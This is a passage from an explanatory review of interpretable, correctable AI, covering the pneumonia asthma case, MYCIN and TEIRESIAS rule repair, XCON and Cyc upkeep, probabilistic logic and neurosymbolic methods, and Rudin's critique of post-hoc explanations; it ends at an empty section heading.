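# AI systems that are accurate, readable and correctable by people: the design requirements and the conflicts between them

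## The five requirements and where they come from

Most artificial intelligence systems in use today learn from examples. A *model* is a procedure that turns an input, such as a patient's test results, into an output, such as an estimated risk of death. Its *parameters* are the numbers inside it that determine its output for each input. In *training*, a computer adjusts those numbers until the outputs fit a set of known cases. A *neural network* is a model made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a smooth nonlinear function to that sum, and passes the result on. The weights are the network's parameters. Neural networks often predict very well, but they are also the standard example of an *opaque model*, one whose route from input to output a person cannot follow even when they can see every parameter.

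Researchers in several traditions, some older than present-day machine learning, have wanted systems that predict as accurately as learning allows, give results people can read, draw on written statements as well as data, keep their knowledge where people can check it, and let people overrule that knowledge. It is difficult to meet all five requirements at once. Most of the conflicts between them already appear in a study of pneumonia patients that began in the 1990s and is small enough to follow in full.

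### The pneumonia study

A project at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University aimed to find which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. Each record listed 46 findings, such as age, blood pressure and chest X-ray results, and whether the patient had died. About 11% had. The team trained the models on 9,847 cases and tested them on the other 4,352.

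One of the eight was a neural network with about 600 weights, which is tiny by present standards. Cooper and colleagues remark that even at that size, it is hard to see what a trained network has learned or to add medical knowledge missing from the training data. Another was a rule learner, which Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. One of its if-then rules predicts low risk for a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5.

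Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that on one of the project's datasets the rule learner learned that patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia. No doctor would accept this rule, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in later slides, *Transparent ML*, that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would deny asthmatics the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

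Ambrosino and colleagues had recognized the general danger of training a model on their records, which covered only inpatients. Any such model relies on the assumption that people who rarely die in hospital would do no worse at home, which is false for asthmatics.

The team decided against using the neural network on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up a weighted score for each finding. The simpler model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could fix that by changing one weight. They could have fixed the network too, by retraining it without the asthmatics, without the asthma input, or with every asthmatic relabelled as a death. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team rejected the network because they could not tell what else in it needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially intensive care, and the network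 might have learned to treat pregnancy as protective.

Two decades later, the researchers' suspicion gained some support. Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model, which sums one readable curve per input and a few for pairs of inputs, on the same 14,199 patients. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they also get earlier and more aggressive care. According to the summary of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rule learner had missed the chest-pain pattern and one for heart disease, and the old network had probably learned both. This is the best argument for having shelved the network, though it is an inference about a model that the team had found too hard to interpret.

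Caruana and colleagues compared the accuracy of readable and opaque models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression scored 0.843. Random forests and LogitBoost, two opaque methods that combine many decision trees, scored 0.846 and 0.849. The additive model scored 0.854 with single-input curves alone and 0.858 with ten pairwise terms added. The 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which puts it roughly level with the best additive model.

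These differences are small. The 1997 study measured the share of deaths among patients whom a model expected to survive, and all eight models stayed within one percentage point of each other over the range the team examined. Cooper and colleagues calculated that telling logistic regression apart from its rivals would take between about 27,000 and 2.6 million patients. On a second pneumonia dataset, however, a network scored 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, so choosing the readable model there meant a real loss of accuracy. Caruana and colleagues give no additive-model score for that dataset, so it is unknown whether the newer method would have closed the gap.

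Clinicians could repair the additive model by deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting the curve doesn't change the average prediction for the training patients, because each curve averages zero over them. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) suggests a repair closer to the cause, which is that the records lacked an input for the care asthmatics were getting. The model could be retrained with such an input, such as whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient. A later study from the Pittsburgh group, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), instead changed the outcome being predicted. It counted severe complications and certain admissions to intensive care as bad outcomes alongside death, so a patient saved by intensive care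 would no longer necessarily look low-risk.

Nobody could check either edit of the curve against patients treated at home, because the data included none. The edits may lower the measured accuracy, because the test patients had received the same intensive care as the training patients. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana concludes that whether a model is correct depends on its use. The unedited model suits an insurer who wants to know how many patients will die under present care, but it needs editing before it guides treatment.

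### Five tests

Put as questions that a given system can pass or fail, the requirements are these:

1. Accuracy: on cases kept out of training, does the system predict as well as the best model of any kind trained on the same data?
2. Human-readable output: does each result come with its grounds, in terms its user already understands?
3. Data and specifications: does the system learn from examples and also follow general statements that people write about the domain or the wanted behaviour?
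4. Inspectable knowledge: can a person find, read and check what the system takes to be true before anyone relies on it?
5. Knowledge override: can a person change an item of that knowledge so that every later output which depends on it changes too?

The 1990s network meets only the accuracy requirement. It produced a probability from a patient's findings without an explanation, and what it had learned was spread across 600 weights.

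The additive model does much better. On the pneumonia data it is as accurate as any other model tried, and its prediction for each patient breaks down into a list of contributions that a doctor can sort by size. Caruana and colleagues also show such lists for predicting hospital readmission within 30 days. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the largest contributions came from 40 hospital visits in all and 19 inpatient stays in the past year.

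The additive model partly meets the requirement on specifications. Doctors can impose a general statement on it if the statement concerns the shape of a curve. For example, Caruana's slides show the age curve, which had dropped implausibly for patients over 100, constrained never to fall. But the statement doctors most needed to make was that asthmatics survive *because* they get intensive care, which a set of curves can't express. Doctors could only specify the consequence, by raising the curve for asthma.

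Inspection depends on the size of a system's *knowledge base*, the part that holds what the system treats as true. Here it consists of 56 curves and pairwise charts, which a specialist can go through in an afternoon. The readmission model has more than 4,000. Caruana and colleagues concede that experts cannot examine that many carefully, and propose sorting them by importance. Sorting helps with the influential terms but leaves a rare, dangerous one near the bottom of the list. The additive model meets the override requirement as far as the mechanism goes, because redrawing the curve changes the score of every later patient with asthma.

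Readable output does not make a network's knowledge inspectable. A *post-hoc explanation*, which is an account of the network's predictions that a separate method produces after training, might show a doctor that age and kidney function drove a given patient's score. This is useful if the account is *faithful*, meaning that it matches what the network computes. But it will not reveal the asthma pattern until the network scores an asthmatic patient, and by then the system is in use. A model can also be inspectable but hard to read. In *The quest for interpretable and responsible artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Vaishak Belle (2019) distinguishes a model whose workings an expert can understand in principle from an explanation that serves the person asking. Belle observes that a very large decision tree may seem impenetrable to a lay person although every branch is there to read.

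People can also overrule a system in two ways. A doctor who sees a low risk score for an asthmatic and admits the patient anyway makes a *decision override*, which rejects one output but leaves the system unchanged. The next asthmatic will get the same low score, and their safety will depend on the next doctor noticing the problem. A doctor who redraws the model's asthma curve makes a *knowledge override*, which changes the system itself. Decision overrides work with any model, however opaque, and a mistaken one harms one patient. A knowledge override requires a part of the model that a person can find and alter, and if the doctor is wrong about asthma, the error affects every asthmatic the system scores.

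### Who asked for what

The oldest requirement is that people can correct a machine by telling it things. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958) proposed an "advice taker", a program that would hold its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and deduce from them what to do. Its main advantage would be that people could improve its behaviour "merely by making statements to it", while knowing little about the program or what it already held. McCarthy preferred declarative sentences to step-by-step commands partly because their effect depends less on their order and on the prior state of the system. For example, a doctor could tell such a program that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and it would deduce the consequences for admission without further programming.

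In the published *Discussion of the Paper*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a machine with millions of stored facts would pick out the ones relevant to a problem. He also objected that even McCarthy's small example, in which the program concludes that one should walk from desk to car on the way to the airport, would need vastly more premises to be sound, since one could take a taxi instead. McCarthy granted that the model would have to grow but held that the conceptual difficulties could be solved at the simple level first. He added that the logic was meant to be faultless, "although its premises cannot be guaranteed". The same limit applies to every later system that accepts human corrections, because a correction is itself a premise.

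Donald Michie, who approached the problem from machine learning, published three criteria for learners in 1988, which *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes. A learner meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. The strong criterion also requires it to give its hypotheses in symbolic form. The ultra-strong criterion requires it to teach the hypothesis to a person, who must then perform better than someone who has studied the data alone. By these criteria, the pneumonia network was a weak learner and the rule learner was a strong one. Testing whether doctors judged new patients better after reading the rules would take human trials, which the pneumonia papers do not include.

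Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* that Michie's scale grades what the machine communicates to the human but not what the human might communicate back. A system could therefore be ultra-strong on this scale even if people had no way to correct it.

Weld and Bansal call a system intelligible if it makes clear which factors caused its behaviour, so that users can predict how a different situation would have changed it, and if it lets users control it effectively by interacting with it. They consider a model more intelligible the better a person can predict how changing one input affects the output, and the more reliably that person can modify the response.

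A reader of the pneumonia model's age curve can work out how a patient's risk would change with age without running the model. The curve is in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. Age contributes nothing at 70 and +0.35 at 86. If the pairwise terms are ignored, a 70-year-old with a total risk of 10% has log odds of −2.20, and the same patient at 86 would have log odds of −1.85, a risk of about 13.6%. The reader can also change this answer by moving the curve. Weld and Bansal regard the ability to answer such "what if" questions as a better standard than the ability to simulate a model in one's head, which is harder to meet and more than a user needs for this purpose.

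The requirement to combine data with specifications comes from Belle's work. *Logic meets Probability* (Belle, 2017) reviews systems that combine logical statements with probabilities. For example, the rule that friends of smokers smoke carries a numerical weight, which makes it a tendency that allows exceptions. People can write such rules, and a learning procedure can fit the weights to data. The case for combining data with specifications rests on objections from both sides. Builders of logical systems think it a fantasy that a machine could infer the world's complexity from data alone, and builders of learning systems think it unrealistic that experts could write it all down.

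Belle then says that a formal language for knowledge lets people scrutinise what the system holds, add new knowledge to it, and describe its decisions through high-level concepts. Belle also credits McCarthy with the idea of scrutiny, although McCarthy's introduction focuses on telling a system things and hardly mentions inspecting what it holds.

This comes closer than anything else in these works to stating all five requirements together. It covers readable output, specifications joined to data, inspection and correction, but sets no standard of accuracy. Caruana and colleagues insist on accuracy, along with the ability to understand, validate and edit a model, but say little about written specifications. The list of five therefore combines what these authors asked for separately.

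### Where the views part

There are five main views on how to meet the requirements, or whether to try. The first is to write knowledge as rules and add learning to them. The second is to train only models that people can read, as Caruana's group did. The third is to keep the neural network but make it predict through concepts that people have named. The fourth is to move factual knowledge out of the network into a store that people can edit. The fifth is to put performance first by training the most capable network available, then test it, read what one can from its internals and edit it where it goes wrong.

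Their disagreement is about three questions of fact. The first is how much accuracy a system loses when its structure is made readable. On one pneumonia dataset the loss was almost nothing, but those records consisted of 46 findings that doctors had already named and selected, and a photograph or a page of text doesn't come with such findings. The second is whether a correction does what its author intended. Redrawing the asthma curve changes the scores of asthmatics, but the new scores may still be wrong, and chronic lung disease or some other related input may still carry part of the old pattern. The third is whether people who can inspect and override a system get better results than people who cannot, given that they may also overrule it when it is right.

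## Writing knowledge as rules and adding learning to them

The oldest way to give a machine knowledge that people can read is to write it down. McCarthy only proposed the advice taker, but in the 1970s computer scientists began to build *expert systems*, programs that apply if-then rules supplied by specialists. A group at Stanford University built one of the best known, MYCIN, which listed the bacteria likely to be causing a patient's infection and recommended antibiotics. Its knowledge base eventually held about 500 rules. A separate part, the *inference engine*, applied the rules and contained no medical knowledge.

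Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, gives two reasons for this division. Doctors can discuss the rules without learning to program, and engineers can reuse the engine by swapping in rules about another subject. Both depend on specialists understanding, at least in outline, how the engine will use what they write, an assumption Davis acknowledges.

### The case for explicit rules

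*Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI* (Belle, 2023) distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people write down, from implicit knowledge, which follows from it by reasoning. Suppose a knowledge base contains the facts that Alice smokes and that Alice and Bob are friends, along with the rule that friends of smokers smoke. It follows that Bob smokes, although nobody entered that fact. The rule covers every pair of friends, including people added later, so it can replace many examples.

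The computer scientist Luc De Raedt points out in AIhub's *Interview with Luc De Raedt* (2025) that when a system proves a conclusion, the proof is in a sense the explanation. The explanation is also faithful, because the proof is the computation that produced the result and not a later account of it.

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Douglas Lenat, who started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common sense for machines, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus list sixteen abilities that a trustworthy system should have. Some are kinds of reasoning, such as deduction, analogy and finding the best explanation for an observation. Others let a system show the reasoning behind its conclusions, give arguments for and against them, withdraw them when new facts arrive, and keep track of the context in which they hold. The list also includes adequate speed and broad knowledge.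 Lenat and Marcus judged that Cyc came closer to having these abilities than the language models of 2023 did. Language models have since become far better at reasoning, but a written knowledge base still has the advantage that a person can find the premise behind a conclusion and change it.

### How MYCIN weighs evidence

MYCIN works backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it finds every rule that concludes something about identity and treats each condition in those rules as a new goal. It continues until it reaches facts that a doctor can type in, such as whether the patient is taking steroids. When the program asks a question, the doctor can type WHY to see the rule that needs the answer. Typing WHY again displays the next rule up the chain. *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) reproduces a consultation in which three such requests lead from a question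 about the patient's general defences to a rule that links steroids with *E. coli* meningitis.

Medical rules are rarely certain, so most MYCIN rules carry a *certainty factor*, a number between 0 and 1 for evidence in favour of a conclusion or between 0 and −1 for evidence against it. Suppose two rules support the same diagnosis, one with certainty 0.6 and the other with 0.4. MYCIN combines two positive values X and Y as X + Y(1 − X), which here gives 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. The second rule removes 40% of the doubt that the first one left. If a doctor deletes the second rule, the certainty returns to exactly 0.6, so anyone can work out the effect of this knowledge override in advance.

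The arithmetic makes sense only if the rules supply separate evidence. Suppose any one of three closely related findings supports a diagnosis with certainty 0.5. A single rule that joins them with "or" gives 0.5 whether one or all three are present, but three separate rules give 0.875 when all three are. According to its own account in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the MYCIN team knew about this problem but left it alone because it caused no clear trouble in practice.

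The team did fix another fault, in how MYCIN weighed conflicting evidence. The original scheme added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the evidence in favour to 0.999, but a single contrary rule of 0.8 would cut the result to 0.199. MYCIN treated a condition as known only if its certainty exceeded 0.2, so one contrary rule could cancel any number of supporting ones. From about 1977 the program divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two values, which gives about 0.99 in this case.

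The 0.2 threshold also made small certainties risky. Two rules of 0.1 combine to 0.19, which is below the threshold, but a third raises the total to 0.271, and other rules that depend on the condition can then start to apply. Deleting any one of the three can stop those other rules from applying. In 1976 Victor Yu was writing rules for meningitis with many values in this range, and believed that other doctors could safely add more if they used the same scale. Jan Aikins, another member of the project, doubted that a doctor in Boston could add a rule without hurting the system's performance.

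An experiment in 1979 suggested that the exact certainty values mattered less than this debate implied. Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's certainty to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.2, the list of likely organisms stayed the same in seven cases and the treatment stayed the same in all ten. With only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases but the treatment changed in only three. Part of the reason is that one antibiotic often covers many organisms, so the result might not hold in a field where each diagnosis needs its own response.

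### Tracing and repairing a rule

Davis wrote a companion program, TEIRESIAS, to let an expert find and fix a fault in MYCIN's rules without a programmer. Davis reproduces a session from December 1975 in which MYCIN listed two possible causes of a blood infection, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert answered that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus* were missing.

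TEIRESIAS displays the rule MYCIN used to infer *Pseudomonas*. The rule gives that organism a certainty of 0.3 if the laboratory has found a rod-shaped bacterium with certain properties and MYCIN has not established which family it belongs to. The expert accepts the rule but answers that MYCIN should have identified the family as Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displays the two rules that could have identified it and marks the condition that failed in each. The expert accepts both rules and agrees that neither should have applied to this patient, so the remaining explanation is that a rule is missing.

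The expert types a new rule in English: if the infection is a primary bacteremia, a kind of blood infection, and the sample comes from a normally sterile part of the body, then there is evidence of 0.8 for the family. TEIRESIAS turns the rule into code and then back into English for approval. The first translation is wrong because the program works largely by matching key words. It has produced four conditions from two, including one that the patient caught the infection in hospital. The expert corrects the translation with a few short commands. TEIRESIAS also compares the new rule with the existing ones and displays a note that similar rules usually mention where the organism entered the body. The expert agrees to add the condition that it entered through the gut.

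When TEIRESIAS reruns the case, all three errors are gone. MYCIN can now establish the family, so the *Pseudomonas* rule no longer applies, and another existing rule uses the family to add *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

A reader can follow this knowledge override from complaint to repair, but the conditions were easy. Davis created the fault by deleting a working rule, and according to the program's records, Davis, a computer scientist, also wrote the replacement. TEIRESIAS checked the repair only against the patient who had prompted it, so the session gives no evidence about the rule's effect on other patients. The session also shows that rules depend on each other in ways that are easy to miss. Adding a rule removed a conclusion here because the *Pseudomonas* rule relied on MYCIN lacking certain information.

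### Rules without their reasons

Before storing the new rule, TEIRESIAS asked the expert for a reason. Davis had added this step because doctors on the project were sometimes astonished by old rules that seemed to make little sense. The expert typed that MYCIN had failed to establish the family and had therefore applied the wrong rule. That reason explains why the program needed a new rule, but not why infections that enter through the gut tend to involve these bacteria.

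Clancey thought that this kind of gap ran throughout MYCIN. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in 1975 on why one short rule was so hard to understand. The rule forbids giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. The 1981 paper explains that the drug builds up in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN contained only the prohibition. A doctor needs to know the reason to judge when to break the rule, such as when a child has a deadly infection and survival matters more than stained teeth.

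The asthma rule from the pneumonia study has the same defect. It was short and readable, but it left out the intensive care that made it true. A person can find and read a rule like this and still be unable to check it.

While building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, Clancey discovered how much the rules left out. Some conditions had reasons unrelated to medicine. One rule checks that a patient is over 17 before checking for alcoholism, on the assumption that children are not alcoholics. Another contains a table with certainties for up to four kinds of meningitis at each of five levels of protein in the spinal fluid. The expert who supplied the table could summarise it in a sentence: low protein suggests a virus, and high protein suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. A newcomer would need that explanation before changing a number in the table, but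 MYCIN couldn't provide it.

When Clancey rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge for a successor called NEOMYCIN, untangling the rules took many hours with their original authors. Clancey concluded that other people would find the rules difficult to modify. This is a serious objection to the claim that written rules are easy to correct, because the people who write them eventually leave and others have to maintain them.

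Clancey's remedy was to have a system also record the causes that justify its rules, the categories that organise them, and the strategy for choosing which to try first. In one demonstration, a program linked each of 40 rules about bacterial meningitis to a step in the course of an infection. It could then explain that alcoholism matters because it weakens the body's defences and lets organisms pass from the throat to the lungs. But recording all this adds to the already large task of writing a knowledge base, and Clancey found that doctors often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct.

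### The cost of upkeep

The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) made daily use of XCON, a rule-based system originally called R1, to configure the computer systems that customers ordered. The version delivered in 1980 had about 750 rules. By 1987 there were 6,200, and about half of them changed every year, or around 60 a week. Wright (1993) cites a similar DEC estimate, that 40% to 50% of the system's product knowledge changed annually, and considers XCON's most serious drawback to be the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid.

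XCON still performed satisfactorily at that size, but each change became harder to make, and DEC began to write a successor in RIME, a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier. Part of the burden came from DEC's product changes, which would also have made a learned model out of date. Engineers can retrain a learned model once they have enough new examples, whereas people had to find and rewrite XCON's rules one by one. But people could also write a rule for a new product before anyone had ordered it, when there were no examples to learn from.

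Cyc is the largest attempt to write knowledge by hand. By 2017 it held about 24.5 million rules and assertions, which had taken well over 1,000 person-years to write. Common sense changes more slowly than a computer company's catalogue, but it has no obvious boundary. Cyc's size suggests that Bar-Hillel was right that McCarthy's approach would need a great many premises.

### What a learner gains from written knowledge

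These costs favour learning from data wherever possible, but a learner can also benefit from being told things. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) illustrates this with a puzzle. A page shows scattered points, some marked plus and some minus, and the task is to predict the mark of a new point from its position. No pattern is visible, and adding more points only makes the page look more random. Then a geographer explains that the page is a map of the world and draws in the coastlines. All the plus points turn out to be port cities. A machine that can use this information improves from chance to 100% accuracy.

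The puzzle is an invented example, not an experiment. With enough data and computing power, a network might have learned the coastlines on its own. Srinvasan and colleagues reply that both are often scarce, and that it would be perverse to withhold knowledge from a machine that needs it.

Their evidence from drug design is more substantial. Researchers gave two kinds of neural network about 100 written definitions of chemical groups and ring structures, and tested them on 73 datasets. A standard network predicted better with the definitions on 71 of the datasets and worse on 2. A *graph neural network*, which takes the structure of a molecule as its input, did better on 63, the same on 9 and worse on 1. These counts show that the benefit was common, but not how large it was. In an older toxicology study, adding the same set of definitions made one rule-learning program more accurate and another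 less accurate, so even true information can make a program less accurate if the program uses it badly.

### Rules that allow exceptions

*Markov logic*, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos described in 2006, gives each rule, such as the one about smoking, a weight so that it can have exceptions. It assigns a probability to every possible *world*, meaning every way of making each basic statement true or false. This probability is proportional to e raised to the power −(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …), where wᵢ is the weight of rule i and vᵢ is the number of times the world violates it.

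Belle gives the smoking rule a weight of 1.2. Since e^1.2 is about 3.3, each additional violation makes a world about 3.3 times less likely. Suppose this is the only rule, Alice and Bob are friends, and we learn that Alice smokes. Two worlds remain, one where Bob smokes, which violates nothing, and one where he doesn't, which violates the rule once. The odds are 3.3 to 1, so the probability that Bob smokes is about 77%. If Bob turns out not to smoke, adding that fact to the system causes no contradiction.

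A learning procedure sets the weights from data. It raises a rule's weight if the rule holds more often in the data than the model predicts, and lowers it if the rule holds less often. For isolated pairs like this one, if nine out of ten friends of smokers smoked, the weight would be the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2.

A weight is harder to read than a certainty factor. If Bob has two friends who smoke, a world in which Bob does not smoke violates the rule twice. The probability that Bob smokes therefore rises to about 92%, although the weight is still 1.2. In a large network of friends and rules, nobody can tell from a single weight how probable a conclusion is.

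ProbLog, a programming language from De Raedt's group, attaches probabilities directly to facts and rules. In Belle's example of this style, if Alice has a 2/3 chance of smoking and the rule linking her smoking to Bob's has a 4/5 chance of applying, then the probability that Bob smokes because of Alice is 2/3 × 4/5 = 8/15, or about 53%.

Both methods can require an enormous amount of computation. If each of thirty people may or may not smoke, there are more than a billion possible worlds, and uncertain friendships add many more. Researchers have found ways to avoid listing every world, but De Raedt still names the computation required as a weakness of fully general systems that combine logic, probability and neural networks, and recommends specialised systems for particular tasks.

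### Rules joined to neural networks

The examples so far start from statements such as "Alice smokes". Neural networks are the best tool for turning photographs and doctors' notes into such statements. Research that joins networks to written logic is called *neurosymbolic AI*. *Symbols and Neurons*, a review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano published in July 2026, examined 273 studies that used symbols to explain or constrain neural networks. In 79 of them, researchers extracted rules from a trained network. In 71 they added knowledge during training, and in 123 they built a hybrid system that combined networks with symbolic reasoning.

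The simplest way to add knowledge during training is to penalise a network for breaking a rule. MYCIN, for example, had a rule that a male patient is not pregnant. Suppose a network that reads medical notes gives a patient a probability of 0.5 of being male and 0.6 of being pregnant. If these are independent, there is a 0.3 chance that both are true, which the rule forbids. The computer can add a penalty of −ln(1 − 0.3), about 0.36, to the usual measure of error and adjust the network's weights to reduce the total. Belle notes in *On the relevance of logic for AI* that, in almost all the papers on such methods, they work much better than leaving the network to learn the rule from the data, and need fewer examples.

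A penalty makes violations rarer but does not rule them out. Some designs restrict the network's possible outputs so that it cannot break the rule. De Raedt regards that guarantee as a reason for trust even where a full explanation is impossible. However, neither approach makes the rule easy to withdraw. Training with a penalty spreads the rule's influence across the network's weights, so deleting the written version changes nothing until someone retrains the network.

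DeepProbLog, which De Raedt and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps the rule separate from the neural network. Its standard demonstration uses pairs of images of handwritten digits. For each image, the network gives a probability for every digit from 0 to 9, and a written rule adds the two digits. The probability that the sum is s is the total of p(a)p(b) over all pairs of digits with a + b = s, where p(a) is the network's probability that the first image shows a, and p(b) is its probability that the second shows b.

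Suppose the network gives the first image a 0.7 chance of being a 3 and a 0.3 chance of being a 5, and gives the second a 0.6 chance of being a 5 and a 0.4 chance of being a 3. The digits can add up to 8 in two ways, 3 + 5 or 5 + 3, so the probability of 8 is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. The probability of 6 is 0.28 and that of 10 is 0.18.

The network can learn to recognise single digits from many pairs of images labelled only with their sums. If the correct sum for a pair is 8, the computer adjusts the network to raise the probability of 8 above 0.54. A small increase in the probability that the first image is a 3 raises the probability of 8 by 0.6 times as much, because 0.6 is the chance that the second image is a 5. The same increase for a 5 raises it by only 0.4 times as much. Training therefore pushes the network towards reading the first image as a 3 and, by the same reasoning, the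 second as a 5.

This design comes close to meeting all five requirements. The rule is readable, and a person can replace addition with multiplication without retraining the network. A user who doubts a result can see which digits the network read. The main limit, as De Raedt points out, is that the proof shows how the system got from the digits to the sum but not how the network read the digits. There is also little evidence about how well such explanations serve the people who receive them. Stan and colleagues found that few of the 273 studies tested anything on people.

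### Right answers from wrong concepts

A more serious weakness of training on final answers is that a system can get every answer right while misreading every concept its rules use. The simplest example is *exclusive-or*. Suppose each of two images shows a 0 or a 1, and the written rule is that the answer is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. A network that learns to read the digits using only the final answers may read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. The system's answers are still all correct, because reversing both digits never changes whether they match.

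This is a *reasoning shortcut*, in which a system satisfies the written rule while giving its terms the wrong meanings. More training data of the same kind will not help, since the reversed reading fits every possible example as well as the correct one does. The proof that accompanies each answer will also look valid. A user will notice the problem only by comparing the network's readings with the images.

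Digit addition is safer, but only if the training pairs are varied enough. When two images show the same digit, their sum is twice its value, so only one reading fits. But if every training pair contains one even and one odd digit, the network could read each even digit as one too high and each odd digit as one too low, and the errors would always cancel. It would read a 2 and a 5 as a 3 and a 4, which still add up to 7. Given a 2 and a 4, it would read them as a 3 and a 5 and answer 8 instead of 6.

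These mistakes matter most when someone overrides the system's knowledge. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Teso and colleagues, 2023) discusses a driving system with a rule that the car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. Even if the network confuses pedestrians with red lights, the car can still stop every time it should. If someone then adapts the rules to let an ambulance pass red lights in an emergency, the new rule is correct as written, but the ambulance may drive at pedestrians because the network's "red light" label doesn't match what the rule's author meant by the term.

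The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. In the exclusive-or case, a few labelled digits are enough to make the reversed reading fit worse than the correct one. Another remedy is to train the same network on a second task. If it must also detect whether both digits are 1, the reversed reading gives the wrong answer for two 0s and for two 1s. Marconato and colleagues also consider training the network to reconstruct its input from the concepts, and designing it to process each object separately. All of these remedies require something beyond the original rule and answers, and labelling concepts takes the human effort that learning from answers was meant to save.

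### Rules drafted by language models

Language models may reduce the work of writing rules. Lenat and Marcus suggest using them to generate candidate statements for systems such as Cyc. De Raedt, who had become pessimistic about programs that write programs, said in 2025 that language models now write programs very well, though not yet perfectly. A rule is a small program, so a specialist could describe one in ordinary language, have a model draft the formal version, and check it before adding it to the knowledge base.

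*Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of such drafts in mathematics. A language model translated competition problems into the formal language of a proof-checking program, and 25.3% of the translations were perfect. Models have improved enormously since then, so this figure does not show how well a current model would do.

Even with better models, people need to check what a draft rule means. A computer can verify that a rule is well formed and that a proof follows from it, but not that the rule expresses what the specialist had in mind. TEIRESIAS's first draft in 1975 was a valid rule, but the expert had to notice that it contained a condition about hospital infections that nobody had asked for. Omissions are harder to spot. If a doctor dictates that children under eight should not receive tetracycline unless the infection threatens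 their life, a draft that leaves out the exception still reads like a sensible rule. The doctor is more likely to catch the mistake by testing the draft on the case of a child with a deadly infection than by rereading it.

How much of a knowledge base people can check depends on its size. One reviewer spending ten minutes on each of XCON's 3,100 yearly changes would need a little over 500 hours, which a company could easily staff. Reading all of Cyc's 24.5 million entries would take more than 200 working years, even at one minute each, and if 99% were correct, about 245,000 would still be wrong.

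## Learning only models that people can read

Builders of expert systems start from what specialists know and may add data later. A second group of researchers has a computer learn the knowledge base from data, but allows only models that a person can read in full. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that courts and hospitals should use such models for serious decisions, instead of opaque models that come with explanations. Caruana's group reached much the same conclusion from the pneumonia study.

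### The case against explaining opaque models

A common kind of post-hoc explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the predictions of an opaque one. Rudin argues that it can't be completely faithful, because if it matched the opaque model in every case, people could use the simple model instead. An imitation that agrees with the original on 90% of predictions is wrong about the other 10%, and its reader can't tell which those are.

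This argument works best against explanations of a whole model, because an explanation of a single prediction can be exact without replacing the model. For example, a program can rerun an opaque model to check that one patient's predicted risk would fall below 10% if their blood pressure were normal. But even many such explanations don't let anyone read the model before using it.

Even an imitation that makes the same predictions may use different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores and found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history. It said that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model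 that uses race can partly reproduce the scores of one that doesn't. Outsiders could not check this by reading COMPAS, because its owner keeps it secret.

Explanations can also leave out too much. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of a picture that most affected a network's answer. Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. The maps show which parts of the photograph mattered but not how the network used them to reach either answer.

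COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know they need to. In a readable model, they could see the omission at once.

### How an additive model works

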